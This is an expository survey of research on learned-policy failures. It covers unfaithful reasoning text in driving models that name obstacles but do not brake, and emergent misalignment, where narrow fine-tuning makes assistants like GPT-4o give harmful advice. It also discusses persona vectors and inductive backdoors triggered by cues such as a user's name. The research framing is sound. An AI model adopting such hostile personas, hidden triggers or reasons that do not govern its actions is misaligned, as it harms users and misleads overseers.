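Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents CUPID as a way to interpret policies and diagnose their failures, but the experiments mostly test whether a policy improves after its developers delete or add the demonstrations that CUPID picks out. A policy can improve this way even if the explanation of its failures is wrong. Agia and colleagues improved π0 on the rope and TuckBox tasks with data chosen using a diffusion policy. This worked because sliding a badly balanced bin is a poor strategy for any robot, so CUPID's scores could help π0 without describing how π0 had learned to slide.

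The tests support a causal claim about groups of demonstrations, but not about single ones. In TuckBox and Bookshelf, the researchers knew which demonstrations were at fault, CUPID mostly found them, and removing them changed what the robot did. Nobody in these studies removed just one high-scoring demonstration and retrained the robot to see whether the demonstration's score was right. Removing one out of about a hundred would normally change the success rate very little, and 25 test runs can't detect a change of less than several percentage points.

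Action influence is better suited to explaining a particular failure, since it identifies the demonstrated steps that made a particular action more likely. CUPID uses it only as an intermediate result and averages over runs, which removes most of the detail. A direct test would be to delete the twenty demonstrations with the most influence on one bad grasp, retrain several times, and put the robot back in the same position. If the features that Swann and colleagues call memorised are specific to a few training episodes, those episodes should also rank near the top for influence whenever such a feature is active during the failure.

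Even an accurate ranking of demonstrations needs interpreting. The TuckBox ranking is easy to understand because the researchers had recorded two strategies and labelled every demonstration with one of them. Dass and colleagues had no such labels for Open X-Embodiment, and their highest- and lowest-ranked examples typically looked alike, often showing the same robot or coming from the same dataset. They suspect that the images match but the actions differ, so that some recordings show the right movement for a scene and others the wrong one. Testing this would require comparing the movements themselves.

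## Driving models that name a hazard and do not brake for it

A ranking of demonstrations leaves people to work out what the top recordings have in common. Some newer driving models appear to explain themselves, writing a reason in plain English before they steer, for example that they will slow down for a truck that has stopped ahead. In October, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) put stationary obstacles in front of one of these models in a simulator. The model's text often identified the obstacle, yet 58.1% of its planned paths ran into it.

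### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

The model was Alpamayo 1.5, one of NVIDIA's family of VLAs for driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the original design. The model receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short text called a chain of causation, and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points.

Alpamayo learns to write these reasons by imitation too. NVIDIA's dataset attaches reasons to 700,000 video segments of people driving. Annotators first watch the two seconds before the driver makes a decision and list anything that might affect it, such as a red light or a cyclist. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the driver's decision from a fixed set of options, and write a reason that refers only to things on their list. This stops them from explaining a decision by something that hadn't happened yet. People wrote or checked about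 a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest by following similar steps.

Observers wrote the explanations in the training text without asking the drivers for their reasons. The model therefore learns to write what an observer would write about someone else's driving, and the text contains no information about how the model itself chooses a path.

The action expert reads the backbone's activations for the images, the motion history and the text. In principle, the images and the motion history could be enough. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that text may only look like reasoning if a separate part of the model produces the action.

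The last training stage in the published design is reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasons and agreement between text and path. But according to the documentation for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the weights that NVIDIA released in December 2025 as Alpamayo-R1, and later renamed, did not go through this stage. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, did go through it. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model has a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and also went through reinforcement learning, but Cercola and colleagues did not test it.

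NVIDIA recommends using a driving model's written reasons to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This works only if those reasons influence the path the model chooses, as a reader would assume.

### Three questions about a missing stop

Cercola and colleagues ask three questions about a car that fails to brake:

1. Availability: do the model's activations contain the hazard?
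2. Authority: does the plan change when the hazard changes and everything else stays the same?
3. Sufficiency: can the trajectory generator produce a plan that brakes in time?

The term "perception-action binding gap" describes cases where the information is available and the generator could brake, but the hazard has too little influence on the plan. Better image recognition would not fix this, because the model has already recognised the obstacle.

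The main test uses pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. The two scenes in a pair are identical, except that one has a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The 58.1% figure comes from 144 scenes with an obstacle and six planned paths for each scene. At six other sites, 65.0% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle.

A bad plan may not cause a crash, because the car keeps making new plans and might correct itself. Cercola and colleagues therefore let Alpamayo drive in a second simulator that reconstructs real recordings. Across 24 scenes, placing a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead raised the share of runs with a front collision from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle.

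The inserted vehicle might have looked unnatural, so another test stopped a car that was already in the recording. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo did react, slowing by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the other car drove on, but too weakly to avoid hitting it in 13 of the 24.

To test whether information about the obstacle was available to the model, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish scenes with an obstacle from matching scenes without one. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning it would correctly rank a random pair, one scene of each kind, 99.8% of the time. Yet at distances of 8 to 12 metres, Alpamayo planned to drive into the obstacle in every scene. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that a probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information. The task was also fairly easy, because the probe only had to detect whether something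 was standing in the lane.

### What determines the planned distance

Cercola and colleagues measured each input's authority over the planned path by removing or replacing one input at a time in 120 clips of ordinary driving and recording how far the path shifted. Removing the motion history changed the forward part of the plan about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In 120 other clips, which showed unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds of pedestrians, the ratio was about twelve. Replacing the written reason with one from another clip had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

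The tenfold ratio is partly to be expected, because any sensible plan depends heavily on the car's current speed. In 6.4 seconds, a car covers 32 metres at a steady 5 metres per second and 96 metres at 15. On a clear road, nothing in the camera image needs to change the plan.

The same objection applies to a comparison on 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to the object (0.009). But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none of the scenes required braking, so a careful human driver might have produced similar figures. The paired scenes and the simulated collisions are better evidence because the car needed to brake in them.

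In one experiment, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead, first pointing along the lane and then turned sideways across it. The share of written traces with a demand to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle also changes the image.

Another reason for caution is that most plans in the main test already braked nearly to a stop when an obstacle was 8 metres away. If the plans for the vehicle pointing along the lane did too, a stronger warning could have changed little. The text and plan would still not match, but the car would have been braking before its text called for it.

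Cercola and colleagues did not trace the weakness back to training, but the recordings suggest a cause. People rarely drive at speed towards something stationary in their lane. In the public driving dataset nuScenes, the researchers found only a handful of frames where a car was doing this. For nearly all other frames, continuing at the present speed is a good prediction, which also produces the copycat problem.

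Two other driving models also responded poorly to hazards. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a hazard and 12% of scenes without one, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM plans from video and has no separate speed input, but it collided as often as Alpamayo in the same scenes. The models differ in too many ways to attribute their failures to one cause, but VaVAM's collisions suggest that removing the speed input would not be enough to prevent them.

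### Making the unchanged model brake

In each refining pass, the action expert computes a direction v and moves the path x a little way in that direction. To test sufficiency, Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a second push:

x ← x + Δt · v(x) − η ∇E(x)

E is a penalty that grows as the planned path extends beyond a safe stopping point. Its gradient ∇E points in the direction in which the penalty grows fastest, so subtracting it shortens the path. The factor η sets the strength of the push. The safe distance is

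d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b

where d is the distance to the centre of the obstacle, ℓ is half the obstacle's length, L is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front bumper, and b is a safety margin. If the result is below 1 metre, the method uses 1 metre. Suppose L is 4 metres and b is 2. For a car 4 metres long that stands 20 metres ahead, the safe distance is 20 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 12 metres. At 8 metres it is zero, so there is no room to stop.

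When given the exact position and size of the obstacle, this guidance cut the share of paths that hit it from 58.1% to 14.5%, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the other six sites. All of the remaining 14.5% came from obstacles 8 metres away. A car or truck that close leaves no room to stop, so part of the original 58.1% was also unavoidable. In the 24 reconstructed scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none, although the car stopped very early, typically with a gap of 18 metres.

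Guidance acts directly on the path, much as overwriting the last layers of π0.5 acted directly on the arm's movement. The experiment shows that the action expert can output a stop and that the network doesn't cancel the guidance, but not that the network would brake properly if it attended more to the obstacle. The unguided plans that braked nearly to a stop at 8 metres are more direct evidence that it can brake hard.

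The researchers also replaced the exact measurements with estimates that small add-on networks computed from Alpamayo's activations. With these estimates, the share of paths running into the obstacle at the six other sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. This is stronger evidence than the probe that the activations contained the information needed to avoid the obstacle, because the estimates had to include the obstacle's location.

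It did not carry over to the reconstructed recordings. Even after being retrained on those recordings, the add-on networks were better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one. This leaves open whether Alpamayo clearly represents the fact that matters most for braking, which is that the vehicle ahead is not going to move.

### Rewriting the reasons

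If the plan changes when one written reason is swapped for another, the cause could be the new meaning or just the new wording. In October, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and two models from other developers, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its reasons and its path as one sequence of tokens. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes an internal summary, rather than the text, to its planner.

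The researchers let each model write a reason, edited that reason, and had the model plan again with the same images, motion history and random seed. They used five edits: deleting the text, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserting the decision from another scene, having a language model replace the decision with a different one, and negating the decision with a fixed template.

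As a control, they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. The net effect of an edit is

effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

where the shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the new path and the original one. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and rewording it moves the path by 0.2, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres.

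Some models' paths move more easily than others, so the researchers also blanked each model's cameras and used the resulting shift as a scale. For Alpamayo 1.5, this shift was 3.28 metres. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the camera-blanking shift. A negative value means the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
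|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

The plans AutoVLA and ORION produce depend more on whether they are given normal text than on which decision the text contains. Both models were trained to plan after a written reason, so an empty or meaningless one may be unlike their training data.

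Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text changed the path no more than rewording it did, but all three changes to the decision stated in the text had an effect, up to 19.46% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. This is probably because the text usually repeats what the action expert already gets from the images and motion history, so deleting it removes no new information, but a contradictory decision adds some. The text can influence the path, but the text that Alpamayo 1.5 writes for itself seldom seems to do so.

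These percentages don't show whether the car followed the edited text, because a two-metre shift in its path counts the same whether it agrees with the text or goes against it. It's also hard to name an ideal score, since a safe car shouldn't accelerate towards a pedestrian just because someone edited the text.

Manalu and colleagues use the two Alpamayo models to compare training with and without reinforcement learning. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone, accepts navigation instructions and can answer questions, so its greater sensitivity to content may have another cause.

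In a further test, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase the object that a model had named in its reason, then had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. The new reasons consistently stopped citing the object. The new path did not always match the new reason, though they don't report how often. This gives some support to NVIDIA's suggestion that developers can use the text to check the model's perception, but the text is a weaker basis for explaining the car's movement.

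Cercola and colleagues' results can't be put on the same scale as Manalu and colleagues'. Cercola and colleagues measured forward and sideways shifts separately, averaged six plans, and did not subtract the effect of a paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues combined forward and sideways movement and used different clips. These differences mean that the estimates that text has a fifth of the cameras' influence, and the cameras a tenth of speed's, can't be multiplied to conclude that text has 2% of speed's influence. The cameras also matter more for steering than for speed, so a fifth of the camera-blanking shift could be a large change or a small one, depending on its direction.

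### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited outputs whose text gave a definite direction, left or right, and compared it with the side on which the planned path ended. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly fewer than expected by chance. For Alpamayo 1, they matched in 59 of 121. For AutoVLA, they matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV, the dataset used for the Alpamayo models.

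The Alpamayo results don't prove that the words and the path are unrelated, because the endpoint is a poor measure of small manoeuvres. Alpamayo's fixed list of decisions includes nudges, in which the car moves slightly aside to pass an obstacle and then returns. A nudge may already be over by the end of a 6.4-second plan, so the endpoint may not show it.

The curvature of the road can also hide a nudge. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 300 metres, it ends up about 6.8 metres to the left of its original heading. A half-metre nudge to the right would only reduce that to about 6.3 metres. For this reason, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, told the model that labelled their data not to treat sideways movement on a curve as evidence of a manoeuvre.

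If most of Alpamayo's left and right decisions were nudges, and roads bent left and right about equally often, the endpoint would match the text about half the time even if every car did what its text described. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" would also be nearly the same, and for Alpamayo 1.5 they were 0.01 metres apart. This result fits that explanation as well as it fits a car whose path does not depend on its text. Measuring how far and in which direction each path departs from the centre of its lane would distinguish the two explanations.

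AutoVLA's high agreement is also ambiguous, because its text and path could both follow the driving instruction it receives as an input, without either depending on the other. On DriveLM, its median endpoints for left and right were 7.06 metres apart, about two lane widths, so its text was mostly about turns, which the instruction can specify, or other large movements. The edits support this explanation, because AutoVLA's path on DriveLM hardly moved when its written decision was replaced with one from another scene or one with the opposite meaning.

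### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning text can help a model drive and still be wrong about why the model braked.

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski and colleagues had a robot policy write out intermediate steps before moving. The main argument for such written reasoning is that it could help a policy apply what its backbone learned from the web to situations that its demonstrations rarely show. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree across the lane. Even if no demonstration contained one, a model can write that the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed, so it can change lanes.

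Some evidence suggests that training a driving model to write reasons as well as plan paths improves its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training reduced the path error of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, measured on the best of six plans. In 75 simulated scenes, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%.

These gains don't require the car to follow its text. Learning to explain the driver's decision may improve the backbone's activations, which the action expert takes as direct input. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as an aid during training. This would fit the finding that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text barely affects its plans.

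Song and colleagues (2025) take a stronger position in *More than Meets the Eye?*. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background information in text form. Planning could remain strong without reasoning or images but got worse without the background text. Song's team therefore proposed the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

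Their experiment compares different models, though. A model that never learned to write reasons has to drive without them, but this doesn't mean that a model trained with reasons ignores them. Alpamayo 1.5's response to altered decisions contradicts a strict version of the hypothesis. A milder version, in which the text rarely changes what the model would have done, fits the evidence well. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in language models, whose written reasoning often failed to mention a planted cue that had changed the answer.

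Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between better reasons and better driving in Alpamayo. An annotator compared the model's reasoning text from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its text was no better, or was worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text had also improved, but the researchers call the overall link inconclusive.

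### Rewarding agreement

Developers can try to connect the text and the path through training. The reinforcement learning in *Alpamayo-R1* uses a simple rule. A program converts the planned path into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The model earns 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. A separate reward comes from a large reasoning model, which grades the text from 0 to 5 against the annotated reason. These are the results for a model of 0.5 billion parameters:

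| Training | Path error | Grade for reasoning | Text and path agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reward for reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them sound better, but they agreed less with the path. A developer who judged the model by its text would have thought it had improved. Rewarding agreement as well raised the agreement score to 0.85, but that score came from the same kind of rule used to train the model.

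Foutter and colleagues argue that matching the final decision to the path is too weak a test, because the steps before it can still be wrong or unconnected. Their model first describes the scene, then gives a justification, then names a decision, and then plans a path. They check five links:

1. The description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
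4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path also fits the justification.

They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent in 40,000 examples, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. A smaller model called Pinocchio, with 4 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these labels, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. They then used Pinocchio as a critic during reinforcement learning:

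reward = −path error + Σ log c

Here c is the probability that the critic gives to a link being consistent, and the sum covers all five links. As in behaviour cloning, the logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. (The training also included a reward for keeping to the required format.)

The researchers trained on driving in the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table compares their critic with two other rewards. In one of these, a judge compares the model's reasoning with the annotated reasoning, as in NVIDIA's method.

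| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Description matches image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward from a judge of the reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward from the critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, using the critic raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased path error by about 4%. Overall consistency was 4 points higher with the critic than with the judge, but the judge was better at making descriptions match the image, which is one of the links the critic assessed least well.

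Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final results, so the model may have partly learned to produce text that Gemini rates highly. In a sample of 100 traces, the majority vote of four human annotators agreed with Gemini on 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the link. But that sample came from before the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it whether the trained model had learned to write text that Gemini rates highly but people would not.

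To test whether consistency helps with rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Gemini then judged whether each model's text and path were both proper responses to the hazard, and whether the path's response followed from the text. The critic-trained model passed the combined test in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in about three (4.6%). The 1.6-fold improvement the paper reports is therefore a difference of only about two scenes.

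The critic-trained model responded to the hazard in its text in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. If the two responses were unrelated, we would expect both in 5.8% of scenes, or about four. Both occurred in five, so the test provides hardly any evidence that the model's path responded to the hazard because of what the model had written.

Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They define a faithful model as one whose path depends on the image only through the text. If a model is faithful and the judge is perfect, every link must be consistent. But a network could compute a braking decision from the image alone, then use it to produce both the path and a matching reason. Every link would appear consistent, even though changing the reason would not change the car's path.

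Text and path can agree because both resemble the same human driver, just as the brake light and the braking occur together because of the same pedestrian. The table suggests this. Rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, although that reward did not depend on the text. The model had already learned to write reasons that fit the expert's driving, so as its paths came closer to the expert's, they probably fitted those reasons better.

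The strict definition also asks more than a driving model could reasonably meet. A sentence about passing cones on the right doesn't give the width of the lane or the curve of the road, so the action expert has to get those from the images. A more practical requirement is that the decision to brake should depend on the text, while the details of the path may come from elsewhere. Editing the critic-trained model's decisions, as Manalu and colleagues did with the other models, would test whether it meets that requirement.

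## Language-model assistants that change character after narrow fine-tuning

A language-model assistant acts by writing text, whereas a driving model's text accompanies its action. Developers train the assistant by the same method, behaviour cloning, which is called supervised fine-tuning when applied to an assistant's text. They collect example conversations and adjust the model to predict the assistant's replies, one token at a time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts only the assistant's tokens in the training objective, so its models learn to imitate the assistant and not the user.

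Fine-tuning examples constrain a model only in conversations like the ones they contain. A model that learns to write flawed code might otherwise stay the same, or it might change in ways the examples don't show. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

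The dataset contained about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with a reply whose code had a security hole. After training on it, GPT-4o sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues used the name emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on many unrelated tasks.

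How often the change in character appears depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is less affected by selection, but neither set of questions represents ordinary use.

As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be enough to cause the change. The two datasets differ in what the reply implies about its author, who is helping a teacher in the security-course version and quietly harming a customer in the original.

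The change also differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving hostile answers to open-ended questions.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that insecure code was not the only training data with this effect. They generated bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. Every set of bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice gave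 suggestions such as robbing a bank.

They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions, and average each feature's activity.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
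3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activations to see whether it removes it.
4. Interpret the features with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them most.

Ten features remained. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

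One proposed explanation is that the model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice would then strengthen a malicious persona, because this makes bad advice more likely. The misbehaviour would spread because the same persona also affects answers on every other subject.

Wang and colleagues chose the ten features partly for their steering effects, so their success at steering isn't surprising. The experiments on the fine-tuned models are better evidence, because the misalignment came from training and subtracting a feature reduced it. But no single feature reproduces the whole change. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, and each training set produced a different mixture of misbehaviours.

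Reversing the change took very little data. The researchers took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%, but the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The hostile answers had nearly disappeared while some of the tendency to write insecure code remained, so the two are at least partly separable.

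Two later studies suggest caution about such quick recoveries. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but traced most of the effect to differences in reply length. Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with this instruction is meant to stop the model from behaving badly without it, and ordinary tests did show less misalignment. But the misalignment returned when the researchers told the model that it writes insecure code.

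### Directions for character traits

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, start from a trait and look for a direction that matches it. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they run a model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, and take the difference:

persona vector = average activations under "evil" − average activations under "kind"

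Adding this vector should make the model act more evil, and subtracting it should make the model act less evil. Chen and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these vectors as a way to monitor and change a model's character.

The persona explanation requires the directions to exist before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that they do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted an "evil" vector from early versions of the language model Apertus and added it to the finished assistant. A vector taken after 420 billion of the more than 10 trillion pretraining tokens raised the assistant's evil score by 44 points. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the feature comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with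 Persona Features* (2026). Steering with single features made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. When they traced these features to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of the spread. In what he calls the inference account, the training examples serve as evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model initially puts the probability that the author is malicious at 1 in 1,000, and malicious authors leave unannounced security holes ten times as often as other authors. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds of a malicious author by ten, so three replies raise the probability to about 50%. In the teaching version, any author would write the insecure code because the user asked for it, so the odds don't change. This arithmetic is only an analogy, because after 6,000 examples it would make a malicious author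 practically certain, whereas GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 6% of the 48 questions.

The other explanation is accumulation. Training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to influence other behaviour too.

### Why training might prefer the general change

Even if a malicious persona exists, training could teach the model only to give bad medical advice, without involving that persona. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds broad misalignment more easily than this narrow change. They could avoid broad misalignment by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones.

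A small calculation shows how a general change can be easier. Suppose training can adjust two numbers, g and n. The first strengthens a persona that affects every answer, and the second affects only medical answers:

harmfulness of medical answers = kg + n

harmfulness of all other answers = kg

The constant k is the strength of the persona's effect. The first line must equal 1 to fit the training data, and training tends to make small changes, so it minimises g² + n². This gives g = k/(k² + 1), so the harmfulness of all non-medical answers is k²/(k² + 1). With k = 1, they become half as harmful as the medical ones. If pretraining has left a strong persona with k = 3, they become 90% as harmful. Adding good answers on other subjects to the training data would force g to zero, confining the harm to medicine.

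The two accounts are therefore compatible, since the persona account describes the general change and the easier-solution account explains why training produces it. Researchers could test the two accounts separately if they could remove the persona and still train the model successfully on the narrow task. If the harm then stayed within medicine, the persona had been responsible for spreading it, but if the harm still spread, the model must have learned some other general solution.

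Nadaf ran a test close to this one on Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model the same replies twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and collected the main directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the collected directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

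But the model with the directions removed also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so it had nothing harmful to generalise. The experiment shows that this kind of fine-tuning depends on those directions, but not that they cause narrow bad behaviour to generalise.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support for the easier-solution account. The researchers tried 29 learning-rate schedules, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found none. However, they tested only one combination of model and subject, and changing the learning rate is a fairly weak way to search for a different solution.

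### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to a generally evil persona. Using the original model's activations, they measured how close each test question was to the average training prompt. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance predicts single answers less well than it predicts these group averages.

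On unfiltered questions, the average correlation was −0.75 for fine-tuned models and −0.08 for models that were simply instructed to be evil. But the second average includes −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so the instructed models don't share a pattern that the fine-tuned models could depart from.

This is good evidence against a complete change of character that affects every answer equally. A persona could still be involved if its strength depends on the question. Wang and colleagues describe features that become more active, which allows for such variation.

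A different experiment is harder to reconcile with one shared evil direction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model Olmo on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction extracted from that same model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing one extracted from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it from 4.5% to 15.3%. Directions from different sets of bad advice resembled each other, so personas may generalise within a style of conversation but not across all styles.

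### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning can also bring out a character that isn't evil. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then acted like someone from the 19th century in answers unrelated to birds.

This fits the inference account well. Someone who uses such names probably lives in the 19th century, and a person of that time would also talk differently about other subjects. A "toxic persona" feature would not explain this, so a persona explanation has to allow for any kind of author likely to have written the data.

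The effect was much weaker in open-weight models until Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added harmless data to the training set in *Homeopathic Learning*. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, on 600 requests that began with the name Michael and were answered with old bird names. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. When they mixed in 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b. It stayed low for users with other names.

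Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every example contains both a bird question and the name Michael, training can link the old-fashioned manner to the bird question, in which case the manner doesn't appear in other conversations. The modern answers to bird questions from James and Alice rule this out. Only the name then distinguishes the old-fashioned examples, so Michael gets a 19th-century assistant whatever he asks about.

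A persona alone can't explain why the same 600 examples have almost no effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. The easier-solution account can, if which solution is easier depends on the rest of the data. The narrow solution was apparently easier for Qwen3-8B at first, whereas GPT-4.1 generalised without any contrasting examples. Nobody has explained this difference.

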